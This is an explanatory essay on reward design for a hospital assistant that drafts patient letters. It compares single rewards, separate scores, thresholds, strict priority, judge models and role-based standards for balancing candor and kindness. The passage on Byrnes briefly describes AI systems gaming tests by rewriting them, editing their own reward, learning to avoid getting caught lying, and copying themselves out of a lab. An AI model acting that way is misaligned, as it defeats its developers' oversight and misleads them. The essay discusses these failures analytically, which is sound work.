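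To validate a reward, developers need a judgment of quality that doesn't come from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how closely the proxy agrees with an independent measure of quality. If the agreement weakens while the average score rises, developers have less reason to trust the score. At the hospital, doctors who haven't seen the scores could judge a sample of letters every month. These judgments take time, and they stop being independent if the developers start training the assistant to satisfy them. They are also useless if the doctors have come to judge letters by the candor score, because the doctors would then approve the letters at (10, 0).

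## Choose between one reward, several rewards and fixed limits

A hospital that doubts its single reward can still train its assistant. It can optimize the reward less, score candor and kindness separately, rule out some letters regardless of their score, or write down its values and have a language model apply them. Under any of these designs, the most candid letter will sometimes not be the kindest, and the assistant still has to send one. The designs differ in who settles such conflicts, when, and whether anyone can check the decision afterward.

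### Four rules and three hospital stays

Take the three ways in which the assistant could handle a patient's stay, with total scores for candor and kindness of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Four simple rules choose among them as follows:

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 for each value | Fails | Fails | Passes | (4, 4) |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
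| Candor first, kindness to break ties | 10 | 0 | 4 | (10, 0) |
| Equal-weight sum | 10 | 10 | 8 | Tie between (10, 0) and (0, 10) |

Other weights would only break the tie, since one of the extremes always has a higher weighted sum than (4, 4).

The required minimum and maximin agree here, but they differ if we add a stay that scores (3, 9). Maximin still picks (4, 4), which gives up 5 points of kindness for 1 point of candor. Both stays meet the minimum, so the hospital needs a further rule to choose between them. Adding the scores would favor (3, 9) by 12 to 8. If the best balanced stay scored only (2, 2), no stay would meet the minimum, and the assistant would have to pass the case to a doctor. Maximin would pick (2, 2) with no warning that it was poor.

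*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) describes several compromises between these rules. One takes the average of the scores and subtracts λ times their variance, where λ sets how much imbalance counts against an option. Each extreme gets 5 − 25λ and the balanced stay gets 4, so the balanced stay wins whenever λ is above 0.04. Another rule multiplies the two scores and takes the square root of the product. It gives the extremes 0 and the balanced stay 4, but an option scoring (3, 9) would rank above the balanced stay, at about 5.2.

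Williams trained language models with rules like these. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on each of 12 principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, and a separate preference model for each learned to predict GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices. A rule then combined the 12 scores into a single reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting Llama model by a large margin to one trained with a single preference model. But when GPT-4 judged versions of a much smaller model trained with different rules, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

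The choice of rule may still matter. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when one answer is much better on every principle, different rules will usually agree. For example, every rule in the table prefers a letter with scores of 8 and 7 to one with 5 and 2. A hospital that wants to compare rules should therefore test them on letters where its values conflict, such as the drafts about the scan.

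### One reward, used with restraint

The simplest design keeps one reward and limits how strongly the system is optimized for it. The hospital might pick the best of four drafts instead of the best of 100, stop training early, and have doctors judge a sample of letters without seeing the scores. This takes little extra work beyond the doctors' reviews. But a single score doesn't show how candor and kindness contributed to it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a system trained on human feedback can justify a decision only by reporting that it maximized the reward.

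The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that stopping early is enough for more capable systems. In *Reward Function Design*, he writes that training shapes a system's motivations to fit its reward, and that if the fit becomes too close, the system exploits every error in the reward. He considers it too crude to stop this process everywhere after a set time. More selective limits could help, but then the system's motivations may depend on the order of its experiences, and it may extend its concepts to new situations in ways nobody intended. He is writing about future AI that learns much as the brain does. A hospital whose assistant only drafts letters can more easily find a good stopping point by reading the letters.

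Another way to improve a single reward is to calculate it from many signals, as Silver and Sutton proposed in a 2025 essay on the "era of experience". For the hospital, these might include the patient's rating of the letter, whether she came to her next appointment, and how well she could explain her result a week later. More signals make it less likely that the reward leaves out something patients care about, which caused the harm in the example with 10 units of drafting effort. But someone still has to decide how to combine the signals, and maximizing a fixed weighted sum of them would still not select (4, 4).

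Byrnes responded that the proposal leaves an unsolved technical problem with two parts. First, the reward may favor something its programmers didn't want, as when a system earns points for passing software tests by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Second, the reward may be right, but the system learns something slightly different from it. Such a system plans using its own learned estimate of what is good, which can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid a highly rewarding, addictive drug because they have learned to care about other things. Some even take medication that blocks the reward. A system that similarly edits its own reward is a serious problem for a programmer who relies on that reward to control it. Correcting the system's estimate afterward may also be too late if its plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory.

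Byrnes also objects to rewards that depend only on visible behavior and its results, because the learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. If a letter hides a risk and the patient never finds out, she may rate it highly, keep her appointment and explain her result as the letter described it. All three signals would then reward the lie. Adding a fourth signal helps only if it detects what the others miss. Byrnes thinks human social instincts avoid this problem because they also respond to what a person is thinking, and he wants researchers to look for artificial rewards that do the same. He says he doesn't have all the answers, and his argument relies heavily on analogies with people, but the hospital can use the point about lying without accepting his forecasts. At least one of its checks should compare letters with the medical record instead of relying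 on patients' reactions.

### Separate scores, with the weights chosen later

The hospital can instead keep the scores separate during training. The reward at each step is a vector with one number for each value. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways to learn from such a reward. Developers can train many policies with different trade-offs, or train a single network on many different weights, which it takes as an extra input. With the single network, a doctor could later raise the weight on candor from 0.3 to 0.7, and the assistant would change its letters without retraining.

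Separate scores also make it easier to correct for bad data. Williams estimated weights for 12 principles from a set of human preferences, and only the principle against sycophancy, or flattering the user, got a negative weight. People had preferred the more sycophantic answers. With a single reward model, developers would probably have had to collect new comparisons to fix this, but Williams could set the weight to zero or make it positive. Doing so slightly reduced agreement with the data, as expected if people's choices favored flattery.

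Knoks and Slavkovik, who approach the subject from philosophy, argue that a vector of rewards is closer than a single reward to how people think about moral decisions. They distinguish an overall verdict from the considerations that contribute to it. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child, you do the right thing overall, but the promise still counted against it, which explains why you feel you should apologize. A single reward can show only that one action scored higher. With separate rewards, a system can also record that the action did worse on one value, so the hospital would know when it owed a patient an explanation or an apology.

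However, most systems that adjust to new weights can't reach (4, 4) at any setting. They choose the policy with the highest weighted sum, because a network can take a short list of weights as input much more easily than an arbitrary rule. Training also becomes harder as the number of values grows. If the hospital varies each weight in steps of 0.1 and the weights must add up to 1, two values have 11 possible settings, four have 286 and twelve have 352,716. According to Park and Sung, most benchmarks for these methods use only two to four objectives, while real problems can have many more. Controlling a jet engine, for example, can involve eight.

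Park and Sung merge many rewards into a few, each a sum of the original rewards with positive weights. If a policy maximizes a weighted sum of the merged rewards, no other policy can do better on one of the original values without doing worse on another, because such a policy would have a higher weighted sum. The method did better than earlier ones in tests that included an environment with sixteen objectives. But merging rewards limits what can be adjusted later. If the system merges accuracy and plain wording into one reward, a doctor can't later ask for more accuracy in exchange for less plain wording.

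Someone also has to supply the weights. Park and Sung note that researchers usually assume users will state them, and have paid much less attention to methods for finding them out. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* offers one such method, which asks people which of two courses of action does better on each value and which they prefer overall. The system learns what each value means from the first kind of answer, and how much each person cares about it from the second. An algorithm then sorts people into groups with similar weights and trains one policy per group.

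This would help the minority of patients who want their odds in the letter, since their answers would no longer be averaged with the majority's. But the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. The paper mentions medicine as a field where such agreement exists. That may be true of many medical terms, but the hospital's doctors could well disagree about whether a letter that leaves the word "cancer" for the appointment is candid. Because each group's policy maximizes a weighted sum, a group of patients who would all choose (4, 4) still wouldn't get it.

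### Minimum standards and strict priority

Unlike a weight, a minimum standard, or threshold, sets a requirement that nothing else can make up for. The hospital might require at least 3 for candor and 3 for kindness, then choose the letter that takes the least time to read from those that pass. The values stay separate, and it is clear why a letter was rejected. Patients and regulators can also understand the rule without knowing how the assistant works.

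Setting the limit requires a judgment about trade-offs. A requirement of 4 for each value still allows (4, 4), but a requirement of 5 rules out all three stays. Scores also contain errors. If reviewers can be wrong by a point either way, a letter that deserves 2.5 may pass with a 3, and raising the limit to 4 to prevent this will reject some letters that deserve a 3. Candor above the limit earns nothing extra unless a second rule rewards it, so an assistant that saves time wherever it can will write letters that barely pass.

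Developers can also try to have a system learn limits from examples. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2019 system that plays Pac-Man, a video game in which the player earns points for eating dots and sometimes ghosts. One policy plays for points. Another learns from demonstrations in which the player leaves the ghosts alone. A third component decides which policy to follow at each moment, and the designers can adjust how much it favors points. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards learned from the demonstrations mix ordinary play with the intended limit, so there is no separate standard for calling the behavior ethical. The hospital would face the same problem if its system learned limits from doctors' old letters. A letter might be short because the doctor thought the patient could not bear more, or because the doctor was busy.

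Strict priority ranks the values themselves. Knoks and Slavkovik describe work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, most recently from 2026, in which a system has a separate reward for each value and a fixed order among the values. The system maximizes the reward for the highest value, then uses the next value to choose among the policies that tie, and so on. No one has to decide how many points of kindness equal a point of candor. But if candor comes first, a letter that scores 7.01 for candor and 2 for kindness beats one that scores 7.00 for candor and 9 for kindness. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so kindness would hardly ever matter. The hospital could treat scores within a small margin as tied, but then the assistant could prefer letter A to B, B to C, and C to A, like the doctor with the 3-point rule.

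Knoks and Slavkovik's main criticism is that a fixed order gives two values the same relative importance in every situation. Saving the child matters more than keeping the promise, but most philosophers think that this priority can be reversed in other situations. For example, keeping a promise to visit a dying friend matters more than sparing a stranger a moment's discomfort. Similarly, the hospital may put candor first when a patient asks about her scan, but kindness matters more than correcting a widower who gets a date wrong in a thank-you letter to the nurses.

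A weighted sum handles some of these cases better. If saving a life counts for 1,000, keeping a promise for 20 and sparing a stranger some discomfort for 5, the promise loses to the life but beats the discomfort. The same weights give both results because the amounts at stake differ. But fixed weights aren't always enough. In the case of the widower's letter, correcting the date would make the reply more accurate, but the hospital may think that this kind of accuracy doesn't count in favor of a reply at all. A defender of strict priority could let the order depend on the situation, but a person or system would then have to recognize which situation a letter belongs to.

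Knoks and Slavkovik also criticize how Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat "achievement", a value that represents the system's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues include it in the order and require only that it not come first. Knoks and Slavkovik think it belongs last, because it isn't a moral value. Suppose the hospital's order is candor, then clearing the day's messages, then kindness. The assistant would send a cold letter whenever that saved a minute, and its developers could still claim that it followed an ethical ranking.

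### Written principles and a judge model

Because a language model can recognize situations that nobody listed in advance, developers can write their values as principles and let the model apply them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text" and describes it as a recent shift in AI research. Its examples include Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

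Developers can still end up with a single number when they use the text for training. In the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, as Williams describes it, a language model picks the better of two answers according to principles from the list. A preference model learns from these choices, and its score becomes the reward. The rubric methods of 2025 and 2026 also turn text into a number. In such systems, the document can describe many values, but they affect training only through the final score.

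Spizzirri argues that written principles don't settle conflicts between values. A system told to be helpful and harmless still has to decide which principle takes priority each time the two conflict. In his view, training turns that decision into a weighting inside a neural network, where even the designers can't read it. This is worse than a weight in a formula, which a critic can at least see and dispute. Adding a principle for resolving conflicts doesn't end the problem, because people can disagree about that principle too.

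Edelman and colleagues find a similar gap within a single principle. Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" fits all three. If developers add "be safe" after something goes wrong, the assistant might start to refuse all medical questions. Knowing how it behaves with two principles doesn't tell developers how it will behave with three.

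A rule's wording can also come to cover too much. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get a user's consent before it acts. Over time it builds such rapport with people that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. They have given explicit approval, but the people who wrote the rule had no reason to distinguish this kind of approval from a free decision. A hospital assistant that patients write to every day for a year could raise the same problem.

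These are good reasons not to treat a list of principles as a complete specification, but weaker reasons to go back to a formula, because a formula can't distinguish the widower's letter from the one about the scan. A judge model can give candor more weight in one letter than in the other, which Knoks and Slavkovik found that fixed orders can't do. However, the hospital has to test the judge to find out how it weighs the values. It could give the judge a few hundred pairs of letters in which the values conflict, compare its choices with those of experienced doctors, and repeat the test whenever a principle changes.

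### Standards for a role, and values with their reasons

People in an organization often settle conflicts by asking what their job requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes the same for AI systems. Developers would align a system with the standards for its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate those standards. Edelman and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, add that people who reason this way are not necessarily maximizing anything of their own. For example, a receptionist may return a lost purse because that is what receptionists do with lost property.

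Roles can change which letters the assistant may send. Suppose that, under the hospital's standards, a patient should learn of a possible cancer from someone who can answer her questions. The assistant should then arrange a call from the doctor that day and truthfully say that the result needs discussion, rather than choose between the blunt draft and the warm one. The standard makes the doctor responsible for giving the diagnosis and the assistant responsible for not delaying it, without setting a general value on candor.

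This works best where a role already has a history. Doctors and nurces can draw on training, professional codes and past cases, but the role of an AI system that writes to patients is new. The hospital would have to negotiate new standards with its staff and patients, who may disagree. Standards also need interpretation. Edelman and colleagues point out that besides text, the law includes procedures for interpreting rules, precedents and obligations attached to roles. The hospital would likewise need a way to decide disputed cases, because written standards alone would be another list of principles.

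Edelman and colleagues want systems to record more about each value than its name or weight, in what they call "thick models of value". A record might say that the hospital values candor because patients have to make decisions about their treatment, and because they need to be able to trust later letters. A score for candor wouldn't show who needs the facts when a patient has asked her daughter to make the decisions. The first reason in the record suggests that the daughter needs them too, assuming the patient agrees.

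The paper describes four ways to structure these records. Designers can restrict what counts as a value, so that wanting money for the sake of something else doesn't qualify. They can require that values connect with what people do, or ask whether a value stays useful from many points of view. They can also require that a new value improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission.

One project used a language model to interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews asked what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words were compassionate. People who disagree about abortion could give the same answer. A survey of preferences might record only which outcome each person wanted, and a request for principles might produce political slogans.

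Edelman and colleagues also suggest that conflicting values sometimes fit under a more comprehensive one. Honesty and tact may both be forms of respect for the listener, and thinking about respect can explain when each should come first. This could help with the patient's scan, since hiding the diagnosis would be disrespectful and so would leaving her alone with it. But two doctors who agree on respect could still send different letters, so a broader value may give them better reasons to discuss without settling the matter.

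The approach is also hard to put into practice. According to the paper, the approach is still mostly theoretical, has few implementations and requires experts from several fields to work together. If the hospital wanted to train an assistant on its records, it would probably need a judge model to check letters against the reasons, and the judge's verdicts would again serve as a reward.

### Does choosing a letter mean ranking it first?

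None of these designs removes the decision between candor and kindness. They assign it to different people or systems:

| Design | What settles a conflict | When |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | A formula, or the reviewers' pooled choices | Before the assistant is in use |
| Separate scores | The weights that someone sets | After training, and again whenever they change |
| Minimum standards | The limits, plus a rule for letters that pass | When someone sets the limits and the rule |
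| Strict priority | The order of the values | When someone fixes the order |
| Written principles | The judge model | Each time it scores a letter |
| Standards for a role | The people who negotiate and interpret them | In advance, and again in disputed cases |
| Values with reasons | Whoever applies the reasons | In each case |

A critic can therefore object that every system that acts has ranked its options, even if its designers say that values are plural. If the assistant sends the candid letter, it has ranked that letter above the kind one, and a single number for each letter could have represented that ranking from the start. Spizzirri makes a similar objection to systems that keep several values separate. To act, such a system has to pick one policy from the Pareto front. He thinks it must do so by a hidden weighting, by an arbitrary choice, or by asking a person every time, which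 is too slow for a system that makes many decisions.

The objection is trivial if a ranking can be about anything. Byrnes discusses a customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This looks irrational if the customer cares about pizza, but it makes sense if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behavior fits some utility function over complete histories. We can always describe the assistant as maximizing a utility of 1 for doing exactly what it did, but that tells us nothing about how it compares candor with kindness.

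To say more than this, the critic has to claim that the assistant chose the letter because it ranked highest. That claim is false if the system first works out which letters are permissible and then picks one of them in some other way. Suppose the doctors would accept either A, the candid draft about the scan, or B, the kind one, and the assistant tosses a coin. Then B is improved slightly. An assistant that had considered the drafts exactly equal would now send B every time, but one that only checks which drafts are permissible would keep tossing the coin if the doctors still accepted both. The two systems behaved alike before the improvement, so you can't tell from a single choice which kind of system made it.

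The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out a formal theory of this kind, which London and Mohseni (2025) summarize in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The person choosing lists the relevant values, considers every way of weighting them, and keeps the options that do well enough under those weightings to count as admissible. If several remain, she can use a further value to choose among them. London and Mohseni note that choices made this way don't have to fit any utility function.

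The hospital still has to define the permissible set carefully. If a stay has to be best under at least one weighting, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are permissible and (4, 4) isn't. If the hospital excludes only stays that are worse than another stay on one value and no better on the other value, all three are permissible. If it requires at least 3 for each value, only (4, 4) is permissible. Most doctors would probably accept only the last of these sets, so choosing from a permissible set doesn't guarantee that the assistant's choices are acceptable.

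Spizzirri regards an arbitrary choice as giving up the claim that a system is aligned with human values. That seems right if the set contains letters the hospital's doctors wouldn't send, but not if they would be content to send any of them. A nurse who picks at random between two equally suitable appointment times hasn't neglected the patient's interests. Asking a person is also more practical than he suggests, because the assistant could refer only the cases where the permissible letters differ importantly, such as in whether they mention cancer.

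Developers could still use a numerical reward to train an assistant to stay within the set, giving every permissible letter 1 and every other letter 0. This reward indicates only whether a letter is acceptable, so the assistant earns no more for making a permissible letter more candid or kinder. It may drift toward whichever permissible letters are easiest to write, so if the hospital wants variety, it has to check for it separately.

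### Looking for a better letter first

Before trading candor against kindness, the hospital can ask whether it has described its options in enough detail. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, a person should expect to benefit from describing options in more detail. They use the framework of Jeffrey and Bolker, in which an option is an event that can be split into more specific ones. For example, "send the candid letter" can be split into "send it after a nurse has called" and "send it without a call".

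Suppose the hospital values the candid letter at 8 if someone calls first and at 4 if no one does. It thinks the two are equally likely, so it values the letter at 6. Once it distinguishes the two versions, it can choose the one worth 8. The same reasoning applies generally, because the larger of two numbers is never below their average and is above it whenever they differ. So if an option's present value equals what the hospital expects it to be worth on closer inspection, and its versions might differ in value, the hospital can expect to gain by looking more closely.

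This is true only if looking uses no resources. If each further distinction uses resources and adds less value than the one before, it is best to stop when the next one is worth less than the resources it would use. If the first four distinctions would add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and each uses resources worth 0.2, the hospital should make only the first three, for a net gain of 1.15.

With more than one value, closer inspection can sometimes remove the conflict. The candid draft about the scan scored 9 for candor and 4 for kindness, and the kind draft scored 4 and 9. Suppose a quarter of candid letters would follow a nurse's call and the rest would arrive without warning. Both versions score 9 for candor. For kindness, the first scores 10 and the second 2, which average out to 4:

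¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4

The version with the call scores (9, 10), so it beats the kind draft on both values. The hospital can choose it without deciding how to weigh candor against kindness, because it would win at any weights.

London and Mohseni prove that this kind of discovery has a positive probability if the person choosing considers it possible in a certain technical sense. That condition assumes much of what the theorem concludes, so the theorem doesn't show how often such options exist. They acknowledge that closer inspection may leave the conflict in place, but conclude that people should treat a utility function as provisional and refine their options and values before they maximize. The hospital would therefore collect the letters on which its values conflict and look for better versions before fixing any weights.

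The same approach can help when people disagree. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and any split seems to give one of them more at the other's expense. Then they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. The hospital's lawyers and nurses might argue over how long a letter should be until they learn that the lawyers need the risks in writing and the nurses want a first page that a frightened person can read. A short letter with the risks on a second page could satisfy both.

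Sometimes no such option exists. If the hospital has too few nurses to call everyone, it has to decide which patients to call, and the others will receive a letter that is less candid or less kind than it could have been.
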